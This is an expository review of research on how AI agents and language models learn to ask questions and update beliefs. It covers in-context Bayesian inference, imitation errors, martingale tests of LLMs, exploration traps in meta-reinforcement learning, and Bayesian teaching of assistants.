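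Each example in a prompt is evidence about the concept and multiplies the odds between concepts. If every example is half as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of 1,024. After enough examples, the wrong concepts contribute almost nothing to the sum.

Prompts differ from training documents because they string together separate examples. A prompt may jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography would not do, and such jumps add error to the comparison between concepts. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most likely answer still becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided that the evidence within each example outweighs the error from the jumps. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is part of that distribution.

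The theory was tested on a synthetic corpus of 1,000 documents from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs both became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. A transformer trained on a single concept gained nothing from examples, as the theory predicts, because it had never needed to infer which concept a document came from. Transformers also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training set, which the theory does not cover. Average prediction loss was a poor guide to how well a model learned from examples. A 12-layer transformer and an LSTM had almost the same loss (1.33 and 1.35), but the transformer gave the right answer 81% of the time and the LSTM 96%.

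There is also some evidence about internal computation. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a linear probe recovered the posterior over the hidden state from the activations of a transformer trained on hidden Markov sequences. The paper notes an open dispute about whether the prior such models use is the finite list of training tasks or the wider distribution the tasks were drawn from.

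### Whose actions the model predicts

In Xie's account, the person who writes the prompt chooses the evidence. Training on prediction does not reward the model for seeking evidence itself, because its outputs do not affect the text it learns from. To produce a model that acts, researchers using prediction have to train it on somebody's actions, and the model's behaviour depends on whose actions they choose.

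Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved its whole history, from the poor early episodes to the competent late ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from a long stretch of this history. Because the recorded behaviour keeps improving, the transformer can predict it well only by continuing the improvement. On a new task, it starts with an empty context and learns by trial and error while its weights stay fixed.

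One test hides a key and a door in a 9 × 9 grid, giving 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and was near-optimal on mostly unseen ones. It matched RL² across the grid tasks and came within 13% of RL² in a 3D maze. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes, because a shorter one contains too little of the improvement between episodes. A transformer trained only on the actions of fully trained experts failed to explore in most of the tasks.

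Algorithm Distillation can therefore teach exploration, but only by imitating how the source algorithm explores. That algorithm learned each task from scratch. If one action revealed the solution in every task, the algorithm would try it only by chance and later drop it, because it is never the most rewarding action within a single task. Imitating a better source would produce better exploration, as Duan and colleagues found when their network learned to match the Gittins index player.

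The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, learns from the actions of somebody who already knows the answer. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built each training example from a record D of interactions with a hidden task τ, a current state s, and the action that an optimal player who knew τ would take in s. The record can come from random play. The model learns to predict the optimal action by minimising log loss, so with enough data and capacity its output approaches

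M(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) · π*_τ(a | s)

where π*_τ is the optimal policy for task τ. Drawing an action from this distribution amounts to drawing a task from the posterior and playing its best action, which is posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence. For tasks with several steps, the proof needs the model to see the actions it has already chosen in the current episode, so that they all fit one sampled task.

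On five-armed bandits with noisy rewards, DPT did as well as posterior sampling and UCB, though it was not trained to explore. It explores because it samples its actions from an uncertain prediction. In a dark 10 × 10 room with a hidden goal, DPT achieved a total reward of 61.5 when given records of random play that averaged 1.1. If the record contained a visit to the goal, DPT went straight to it.

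### Four boxes and a label

DPT uses evidence well but can fail to gather it. Suppose one of four boxes gives a prize worth 1 every time the player opens it, and the other three are empty. In each round, the player can either open a box or read a label that names the right one. Reading the label earns nothing.

Posterior sampling picks a box that might hold the prize, and if that box is empty, it picks another. It never reads the label, just as it never pulls the informative arm of the eleven-armed bandit. The table gives average total rewards.

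| Rounds | Posterior sampling | Reading the label first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 9 |

The Bayes-adaptive player opens a box if there is only one round and otherwise reads the label first. No amount of data could teach DPT to do this, because its expert knows where the prize is and never reads the label. But if the record happened to include a random play that read the label, DPT would go directly to the right box.

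The shortfall in this game never exceeds half a prize, however long the game lasts. Lee and colleagues likewise show that in small problems with many episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Posterior sampling therefore works well in long games where ordinary actions are informative. It works less well for an assistant with one chance to ask a clarifying question before booking a flight. Nobody who already knew the user's wishes would ask that question, so posterior sampling would skip it, just as it skips the label.

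### Treating one's own actions as evidence

The second problem with imitation is an inference error in which the model treats its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the contents always opens the box with the prize, so a model trained on recordings of this expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose without information about the contents, it picks each box with probability one half. But once its choice is in the context, the model treats it like an expert's choice and predicts the prize with certainty.

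Rewards may fail to correct the error. In another of their examples, an expert plays a five-armed bandit, choosing the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose that an imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Its belief that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it also counts its own choice as an expert's, the belief becomes

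(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

An unsuccessful pull has made the arm look better to the imitator. In one simulated run, arm 1 was the best arm, but the imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five rewards.

The correction comes from the theory of causation. The expert's choice depended on the hidden task, so it carries information about the task. The model's choice did not, and it should enter the calculation as an intervention, written do(a), which cuts the link from the task to the action:

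P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

This rule no longer includes the expert's action probability P(a | θ), so only the consequence o counts as evidence. With this rule, all three simulated runs that Ortega and colleagues show ended up mostly choosing arm 1.

Reinforcement learning gets this right automatically because a policy that trains on its own actions cannot have chosen them with knowledge of the task. This is why the policy's action probabilities cancelled out in the derivation of Bayes-adaptive behaviour. For imitation, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching", in which the model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the model assigned to the expert's choice. Recordings alone are not enough, because they do not show what the same expert, in the same hidden task, would have done after the model's action. DPT avoids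 the problem in a similar way. Its labels are the actions an expert would choose given a history that the expert did not produce, and Lee and colleagues require that the actions in that history depend only on what was visible at the time.

Language models are exposed to the problem because their context contains both their own words and the user's. Suppose an assistant writes "since you prefer a direct flight" when the user has said nothing about it. In human text, somebody who writes this usually knows it, so a pure predictor would continue as if the preference were established and would not ask about it. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small if the user's words reveal most of what is hidden, and large if they are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more data. A question is also most useful when the request is ambiguous.

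### The martingale test

All of this assumes that the underlying predictions are close to Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this using a property that exact Bayesian prediction must have when the order of the observations is irrelevant. Given n observations, the prediction for the next one must equal the prediction for any later one:

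p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k

Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads three times in four tosses. With a uniform prior, a Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. If the predictor samples the fifth toss from its own prediction, the probability of heads rises to 5/7 after an invented head and falls to 4/7 after an invented tail. The average is (2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 2/3. Invented data should not change the prediction on average, because they contain no new information about the coin. A sequence of predictions with this property is called a martingale.

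Falck and colleagues gave language models a series of observations, had them generate continuations, and checked the continuations for drift. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. After 50 coin tosses, continuations of 25 tosses mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception, but continuations of 100 tosses fell outside it more often. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. With patients' symptoms and diagnoses written as text, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from Bayesian behavior. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

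The result rules out textbook exact inference. An unusual prior over the coin's bias cannot explain the models' failure, since at these sample sizes all reasonable priors give nearly the same answer, but a prior under which order matters could. Order matters in real text and in the hidden Markov models in Xie's theory, so even a perfect Bayesian trained on such documents could fail this test. Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples changed their small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%.

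The martingale test also misses the prize-or-frog error, in which a model treats its own guesses as facts. When the deluded model picks a box, the probability it assigns to the prize being in box 1 jumps from one half to either zero or one, but the average is still one half, so the model can pass the test.

### Replies and newer tests

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact equivalence fails and measure the extra log loss per prediction compared with the exact Bayesian. After 256 binary observations it was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version, once they had mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution as a safeguard. These losses are small, but simply counting frequencies would do nearly as well after 256 observations. Short sequences are a better test because raw frequencies give probability zero to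 any symbol that has not yet appeared. On these sequences, Qwen's predictions, averaged over different orders of the same data, stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian ones. On a harder regression task, the 7B model's extra loss was 0.39 bits with 25 data points and 0.13 with 100. An information seeker has to decide early, when data are few and the approximation is least accurate.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answered the same question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in view. Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief but takes a while to reach it. Their accuracy figures make this hard to accept as it stands. On a test of common sense, Llama's settled answers were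 right 50% of the time, against 78% when it was asked each question once in the normal way. Putting five independently drawn answers into the prompt brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues stress that a stable belief need not be well calibrated.

Another test examines how beliefs change during reasoning. A Bayesian who expects to become more confident should already be more confident, so the starting belief should not predict the direction of later changes. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a second model rate the belief expressed at each step of a chain of thought, and fitted a line to the changes. In 51 of 54 set-ups, covering GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, beliefs tended to move further in the direction in which they already leaned. Random errors in the ratings would have pushed the result the other way. But a model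 would also produce this pattern if it stated its view cautiously at first and firmly later, without changing what it would bet. On forecasting questions, set-ups in which the tendency was stronger made less accurate predictions, which suggests that the pattern is not just a matter of style.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, 2026) finds that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context, but that they do drastically better when they can reason and run code, even when the posterior has no exact formula. A model that writes a program to compute the posterior has an explicit belief, so this success does not support the claim that prediction alone makes models implicitly Bayesian. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gives models evidence over several turns of conversation, in some tasks through a simulated user with a persona. It reports that better inference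 of a hidden quantity did not reliably lead to better predictions of outcomes that depend on it. This gap matters for asking questions, because the value of an answer depends entirely on how the assistant uses it.

### What prediction leaves out

Prediction can give a model an approximate belief about its task, and imitation can give it the habits of the people or programs that produced the data. People often ask clarifying questions in text when they don't know the answer, so a pure predictor will sometimes ask too. But many other people didn't ask because they already knew the answer from a shared history that the text doesn't mention. A model that imitates them acts as if it had their knowledge.

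Even a model that perfectly imitated people as ignorant as itself would be Bayes-adaptive only if those people were. In the earlier example, the user wants A with probability 0.7 and answers questions correctly 90% of the time. If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.10, asking earns 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 on average and guessing A earns 0.70. If half the writers in the training data asked and half guessed A, a perfect predictor asks half the time and earns 0.75 on average. Log loss penalises it for asking more often than the writers did, although asking every time would earn 0.80. A training objective that included the user's outcome and the burden of the question would favour asking every time.

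## The objection that policy gradients may never learn to ask

Critics of policy gradients can accept that the best memory-based policy is Bayes-adaptive but doubt that training reaches it. Asking a question increases reward only if the policy uses the answer, and the policy can learn to use answers only if it asks questions. At the start of training it does neither reliably, so a policy that improves in small steps may never learn to do either.

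### A model with two parameters

Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the assistant earns 1 for serving the right one and 0 for the other. It asks the user with probability p, which reduces its reward by c, and the answer is always correct. After asking, it acts on the answer with probability u and otherwise guesses. A guess is right half the time, so the expected reward is

R = (1 − p) · 0.5 + p · [u + 0.5(1 − u) − c] = 0.5 + p(0.5u − c)

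A policy gradient changes each parameter according to its slope:

∂R/∂p = 0.5u − c and ∂R/∂u = 0.5p

Let c be 0.1. The best policy always asks and always follows the answer, which earns 0.9, against 0.5 for guessing. But the slope in p is negative whenever u is below 0.2, so training pushes an assistant that uses fewer than 20% of its answers to ask less. The slope in u is proportional to p, so an assistant that hardly ever asks gets almost no signal to use answers. If p reaches zero while u is still below 0.2, training is stuck, because asking slightly more would lower the reward and raising u would change nothing when there are no answers to use.

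The outcome depends on the starting point. If both parameters change at rates equal to their slopes, the sum p + u changes at the rate 0.5(p + u) − 0.1. The sum therefore grows if it starts above 0.2, but if it starts below 0.2, it shrinks until the policy stops asking questions.

| Asks (p) | Uses answers (u) | Slope in p | Slope in u | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.100 | 0.250 | Always asks and follows the answer |
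| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.025 | Always asks and follows the answer |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.075 | 0.025 | Never asks |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.025 | 0.005 | Never asks |

An untrained assistant that chooses at random between asking and guessing starts in the first row and succeeds, so the trap is not universal. Three things make the trap more likely. First, a question may be one of hundreds of possible actions, so p starts close to zero. Second, c may be large. The sum has to exceed 2c, which is 0.8 when c is 0.4, even though asking would still earn 0.6, against 0.5 for guessing. Third, using answers may be harder to learn than asking for them. If u improves at less than one twenty-fifth of the rate assumed here, even an assistant that begins by asking every time but ignoring the answers stops asking before it has learned to use them.

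### When exploring has a price

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes the same trap in meta-reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the trap requires that exploring sacrifices immediate reward and that it raises later reward only if the policy then reliably uses what it found.

Norman and Clune built a bandit with both properties. The first arm always pays 0.5. The other arms pay nothing on average across bandits, but the best of them usually pays much more than 0.5, so a good player searches for it and then stays with it. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the safe arm and collected exactly 50 over 100 pulls. Its average over all five runs was 56, while posterior sampling earned 123. Norman and Clune then lowered the safe arm's payoff to zero. The new version offered less reward, yet RL² explored and scored well. This comparison is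 the best evidence in the paper, because the two versions differ only in how much reward a player gives up by exploring. It shows that RL² could learn to search, and that a safe reward was enough to prevent it from doing so.

Two further tests gave similar results. One was a dark room with hidden rewards between −4 and 2. A new location gave an average reward of −1, and exploring was worthwhile only if the agent returned to the good locations more than three times. RL² and VariBAD rarely moved. The other test was a maze whose visible targets could be treasures or traps. Both methods learned to spin in place and scored exactly zero in every run.

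An earlier method, E-RL², trains the policy without penalizing it for rewards it gives up during initial exploration. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested RL² on a grid game in which the meaning of the tiles and the effect of the controls change from task to task. RL² would find one goal square and then stop exploring. E-RL² sets aside the first episodes of each task for exploration and counts their rewards as zero when it computes the gradient. The network still receives those rewards as inputs, so it can learn from them within the task. E-RL² achieved the best final score in the grid game and solved many mazes that RL² solved only occasionally.

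In the two-parameter model, E-RL² removes c from the slope in p, leaving 0.5u. This is never negative, so training no longer discourages questions. But the policy also stops learning about the penalty for asking. If c were 0.6, asking would reduce total reward even for an assistant that followed every answer, and E-RL² would still train it to ask. Removing c also leaves the slope in u unchanged. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions the related drawback that ignoring the early rewards makes the training signal sparser.

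### When exploring is free

Agents may not learn to explore even when exploring doesn't lower their score. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gave agents one episode to explore and scored only what came afterwards. In one grid world, four coloured buses lead to unknown destinations, and a map shows where each one goes. The E-RL² agent ignored both the buses and the map and walked to the goal, earning no more than an agent that never explores. In a kitchen task, it checked the fridges only sometimes.

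Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot cook has no reason to look for the ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them. In the two-parameter model, this is the case where c is zero and both p and u are small. The assistant then gets almost no push towards asking, even though nothing pushes it away.

They also calculated how much extra training the circularity can require. In their simplest example, one action during the exploration phase reveals the task, and each task has one rewarding action. They proved that learning to explore and learning to use what exploration reveals takes on the order of |A|^H · |M| times as many samples when done together as when done separately, where |A| is the number of actions, H the length of the exploration phase and |M| the number of tasks. With ten actions, three steps and 20 tasks,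 that factor is about 20,000. The proof concerns a form of Q-learning that stores a separate value estimate for each action in a table, rather than following a policy gradient. A neural network can generalise between cases, so the factor may be much smaller in practice.

Their remedy, DREAM, uses an identifier for each training task, which the agent will not have later. One policy learns to act from a compressed code of the identifier, so it can learn to cook before any exploration has found the ingredients. The compression discards details that do not affect the reward, such as the colour of the walls. A separate exploration policy is rewarded at each step for how much that step improves the prediction of the code from its history, minus a small penalty for taking time. On a new task, the first policy acts on the code predicted from exploration instead of the one computed from the identifier.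 DREAM visited the map and then took the right bus. In a 3D world where a sign names the colour of the object to collect, it was the only method tested that learned to read the sign.

In the model's terms, DREAM raises u without needing any questions. Norman and Clune's First-Explore also trains two policies, but it doesn't need task identifiers. The exploring policy learns to imitate those of its own episodes after which the other policy beat its own previous best, regardless of how much reward was given up while exploring. After training, a search picks the number of exploration episodes that gives the highest total reward, including any losses from exploring. First-Explore earned 128 on the bandit with the safe arm. In the dark rooms it earned 2.0 over ten episodes, about ten times as much as RL² or VariBAD.

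These successes are limited as models for an assistant because neither method decides after every answer whether another question is worth asking, as a Bayes-adaptive agent does. First-Explore explores for the same number of episodes in every task, and DREAM assumes a separate exploration phase that is long enough to reveal everything relevant. Norman and Clune also warn that a policy trained to explore regardless of reward could be unsafe, since a robot cook might damage the kitchen to learn something about a recipe. The comparisons with RL² also don't isolate the effect of separate training, because both methods changed the learning algorithm too. DREAM uses Q-learning, and First-Explore learns by imitating its own best episodes.

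### Six kinds of task with known solutions

Unlike these experiments, *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) looks inside the networks to find out what went wrong. It uses six kinds of task for which both the true belief and the best policy can be computed.

- In a two-armed bandit, each arm pays with a fixed unknown probability.
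- In a changing bandit, each arm switches at random between two payoff probabilities.
- In the Tiger task, one door hides a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. Listening costs 1 and indicates the tiger's position correctly 70% or 80% of the time, depending on the version.
- In the moving version of Tiger, the tiger also changes sides with a probability of 10% at each step, so old information goes stale.
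- In the oracle bandit, as in the eleven-armed game of Wang and colleagues, one arm gives a low payoff that reveals which of the other ten pays 5. This arm, the oracle, pays a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a payoff of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the best.
- In the cart task, a cart moves along a track towards a hidden goal at one end or the other, guided by a noisy measure of its distance.

They compared two agents that were identical except for how they learned. Both had a recurrent network whose output passed through a narrow layer before reaching the policy. In the standard agent, RL², a policy gradient based on reward trained every part. In the other, a predictive module learned to forecast the next observation and reward, and its prediction error alone trained the recurrent network and the narrow layer. The policy gradient trained only the small network that chose actions. Unlike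 DREAM, the predictive agent never received the identity of the task.

Both agents came close to the best possible return on most tasks, but only the predictive agent did so on the moving Tiger with 70% accuracy and on the oracle bandit. On the oracle bandit, RL² learned to pull the oracle arm first but did not consistently use the information it got from doing so.

That is only half of the predicted failure, and the payoffs may explain why. Pulling the oracle arm gives up 0.85 on average, and each of the five remaining pulls then earns 5 instead of 1.4 if the player follows the answer. Ignoring discounting, consulting the oracle is worthwhile once the player uses about 5% of its answers. An agent can easily pass this low threshold and learn to ask. Learning to match each of ten payoffs to its arm is harder, and RL² never fully learned to do it.

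The predictive module helps with this step. After a payoff of 0.3 from the oracle, the module has to forecast the payoff from pulling each arm. If its forecast for arm 3 is wrong, the error corrects the memory even if the policy has not yet learned to prefer that arm.

Kuo and colleagues compared the networks with the ideal using the two-way translation test that Mikulik and colleagues had applied to their agents. The table shows a small network's error in reconstructing the agent's narrow layer from the true belief. A large error means the layer holds something the belief does not determine.

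| Task | Near-optimal return | Error for RL² | Error for the predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Both | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| Changing bandit, identical arms | Both | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | Both | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Moving Tiger, 70% accuracy | Predictive agent only | 0.071 | 0.023 |
| Oracle bandit | Predictive agent only | 0.513 | 0.023 |
| Cart | Both | 0.305 | 0.132 |

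Translating in the opposite direction, from the agent's layer to the true belief, gave more mixed results. On the changing bandits and the ordinary Tiger tasks, the belief could be recovered from RL² at least as accurately as from the predictive agent, so RL² had the necessary information but stored other things with it. On the oracle bandit, RL² encoded the belief poorly, with an error of 0.065 compared with 0.0008 for the predictive agent. RL² also chose poorly on this task, but the comparison cannot establish whether the poor beliefs caused the poor choices or the reverse.

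Kuo and colleagues also trained the predictive agent's memory with both the policy gradient and the prediction error. Adding the policy gradient brought the agent's states no closer to the true beliefs, so the match between them came from training on prediction error.

The predictive agent also did better when the tasks changed. After training on the moving Tiger with 70% accuracy, it scored −15.9 on the version with 80% accuracy, close to the optimum, while RL² scored −25.6. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to its better representation, but RL² had already done worse on the training version, so some of the gap may have carried over. In a second test, the agents first learned oracle bandits in which the winning arm was always among the first five, and then trained on bandits in which it was among the other five. The predictive agent learned the new set significantly faster. Because both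 agents trained on the new set, this test measures how quickly they relearn, not whether they can handle an unfamiliar task without further training.

### A Minecraft assistant that stopped building

The hidden part is small in all of these tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues tested policy gradients on an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A simulated person, who imitates recorded human players, builds a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft. The assistant sees what the person does but not the house plan. The pair gains 1 point for every correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 point for every incorrect one. PPO easily learned to build when it could see the plan. The table shows the results when it could not, averaged over 1,000 houses outside the training set. Each PPO variant keeps the changes from the row above.

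| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with recurrent memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without recurrent memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| PPO rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| PPO with an extra loss for placing correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

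Laidlaw and colleagues blame noise in the reward. The reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes loses a point, and long episodes add more noise. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. PPO has to learn to predict the plan and to act on its prediction at the same time, from this reward alone.

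The trap resembles the one in the two-parameter model. Acting on a block increases expected reward only if the action is right more than half the time. An assistant that is right less often learns to stop acting, and then gets little feedback about which blocks would have been right. But this assistant could watch the person build, so it never had to ask for information or give up reward to get it. Its failure was in using information, as with RL² on the oracle bandit.

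One part of AssistanceZero's network predicts the block at every position in the finished house, learning this from the true plans of the training houses. Another part predicts the person's next action. A tree search then simulates possible sequences of moves and scores them by averaging over the predicted plans. The policy learns to choose the moves that the search selects. The resulting assistant built 27% of the house and saved the person 42 actions.

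After training, the assistant still built 27.3% of the house when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and let the policy act alone. A policy that maps its history directly to an action can therefore represent the better behaviour, even though PPO failed to find it. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from predicting the plan and how much from training with search, because AssistanceZero introduced both together.

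### The reply: faults of optimisation

Supporters of the first view can accept all these results. The proof establishes which policy is best, and in the two-parameter model that policy always asks and always follows the answer. RL² explored once the safe arm gave no reward, and the policy trained by AssistanceZero worked without search. Supporters can attribute the failures to optimisation and expect better signals, more data or larger scale to fix them.

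One signal that is easy to add is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for choosing randomly. Wang and colleagues used one in their bandit experiments, with a weight that fell from 1 to 0 during training. In the two-parameter model, an assistant that ignores all answers would normally stop asking. With a bonus of weight 1, it still asks about 47% of the time, because the bonus offsets the 0.1 penalty for asking. That gives it plenty of answers to learn from. The bonus also makes it act more randomly after an answer, but it still learns to follow the answer often enough for u to reach 0.46, above the threshold of 0.2. As the bonus fades, both parameters can rise to 1.

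This may help explain why Wang's network mastered its version of the oracle bandit while Kuo's RL² agent did not. But the two experiments also used different kinds of recurrent network, so the bonus may not be the reason. Bonuses also do not always work. HyperX, which rewards visits to unfamiliar states and gradually withdraws this reward, still did badly in Norman and Clune's dark rooms and mazes.

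More data helps only a policy that has not yet settled. Norman and Clune report that methods that had got stuck stayed stuck after longer training, as the model predicts once p has reached zero. A better starting point is more promising. A language model can already use an answer before reinforcement learning begins, which corresponds to a high u, so its first useful questions should be rewarded immediately. Whether this advantage is enough has to be tested, and researchers have described a similar trap in language models, called information self-locking.

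The argument from scale has some support. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly show abilities that once required specially designed training schemes. Their main example is DeepMind's AdA, which learned to experiment in a vast range of tasks. But Norman and Clune point out that, according to its developers, AdA always maximised the reward of the current attempt, not the total over all attempts. Its tasks may therefore never have required it to give up reward for information. If so, its success is little evidence about whether an assistant would learn to ask questions that lower its reward now but benefit it later.

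The reply supports the claim about the best policy better than the claim about training on reward alone. DREAM and AssistanceZero succeeded because the trainer knew the hidden task or plan and used it to teach the agent. A trainer with the same knowledge could also reward each question according to how it changes a computed posterior. Kuo's predictive agent was trained without that knowledge, but it also learned its beliefs from a signal other than reward. A trainer who controls a simulator can easily supply these signals. With real users, whose goals nobody has recorded, it is easier to get a training signal from predicting what the user says or does next.

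## The view that beliefs must be supplied explicitly

In the experiments where policy gradients failed, the agent had to learn from reward both what to believe and how to act on it. Some researchers avoid this by computing the belief themselves. They then use it to generate behaviour for a model to imitate, to compute rewards during training, or to decide during the conversation whether the model should ask a question.

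### A Bayesian program as teacher

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a simulated flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each of the 624 possible users has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and cost. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. Because there are so few possible users, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by giving each user equal probability and, after each round, shifts probability towards the users who would have made the observed choice.

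Language models did much worse than this program, and most hardly improved after the first round. Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on recorded conversations. In one set, the assistant was the Bayesian program, which made mistakes in early rounds. In the other, it was an oracle that always recommended the flight the user wanted. Models trained on either set learned to improve from round to round, but those trained on the Bayesian recordings did better, and they made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program about 80% of the time.

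The model probably learned less from the correct answers because the oracle, like the fully informed experts in earlier imitation experiments, uses information the model does not have. The Bayesian program's guesses, even the wrong ones, follow from evidence that is also available to the model.

The assistant in this task only watches the user choose, so the experiment teaches belief updating but not information seeking. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, used a teacher that also chooses questions. It keeps an approximate belief q of a fixed mathematical form, such as a bell curve for each of a user's preferences. After question aₜ and answer yₜ, the new belief is the q that maximises

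E_q[log p(yₜ | θ, aₜ)] − KL(q ‖ qₜ₋₁)

The first term favours hypotheses under which the answer was likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous belief, which penalises changes that the answer does not justify. The maximum is the exact posterior if the fixed form can express it, and an approximation otherwise.

The teacher then asks the question with the highest expected information gain,

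EIG(a) = H[p(y | a)] − E_q H[p(y | θ, a)]

where H is entropy. The first term measures how uncertain the teacher is about the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew θ, for instance because the user answers carelessly. If the answers contain no such noise, the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. This rule ignores what the information is worth. It suits puzzles with a fixed number of questions, but it cannot teach a model when a question isn't worth asking.

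Li and colleagues tested three puzzles:

- In circuit decoding, three hidden logic circuits produce a table of 24 bits. The player may reveal 18 of them and must deduce the rest from the kinds of gate available.
- In film recommendation, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight attributes of films. The player asks the user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends one of 40 others.
- In word guessing, the secret is one of 40 words, and each guess brings feedback on its letters. The player has at most 40 attempts.

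The student model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on recordings of the teacher solving separate puzzles. One version of the student learned only the teacher's actions. The other also learned to write down the teacher's belief, such as the list of words still possible, before each action.

| Puzzle and measure | Before fine-tuning | Actions only | Beliefs and actions | Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
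| Circuits: all three correct | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Films: user's best film recommended | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Words: average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Actions alone were enough for the circuits, where the revealed bits make up most of the solution, but not for the films. Li and colleagues traced the failure by replacing parts of the process. Giving the action-only student its teacher's questions and answers left its success rate at 8.5%. Letting a Bayesian program choose the film based on the student's own questions raised the rate to 30.5%. The student had therefore gathered useful information and failed to use it, much as RL² learned to consult the oracle arm but not to follow it consistently. The action-only student failed similarly in the word games. In 150 of its 155 unsolved games, its guesses had already ruled out every word but the secret one.

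Writing the belief down fixed most of these failures but introduced a new kind. The belief-writing student failed in 9 of 400 word games, usually because it had mistakenly dropped the secret word from its list. Its teacher never makes this mistake, so the recordings contain no example of recovering from it, and the student usually repeated the same guess until it ran out of attempts.

The quality of the teacher's questions mattered more than the precision of its beliefs. The belief-writing student solved 93% of the circuit puzzles, but 59% when the recorded questions were random and 84% when an exactly Bayesian teacher replaced the approximate one. The action-only student of a 70-billion-parameter language model solved no circuit puzzles, so practice with well-formed dialogues does not explain the gains. However, each result comes from a single training run. Small differences in these experiments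 mean little, because two action-only word students trained on identical data differed by almost four attempts.

### Opposite results on transfer

Qiu and colleagues found that what their models had learned about flights carried over to hotels and to a web shop with real products. The shop is a useful test because it has too many possible preferences for anyone to easily write an exact Bayesian program. The models also improved from round to round with 500 human participants.

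Li and colleagues found almost no transfer when they trained students on two of their puzzles and tested them on the third. The student tested on circuits solved none, and its questions provided enough information to determine the circuits in only 5% of cases, compared with 46% for the model before fine-tuning. The student tested on words needed 30.0 attempts instead of 30.6, and the one tested on films found the best film 2.8% of the time instead of 2.2%. All the students could still solve the two puzzles they had trained on.

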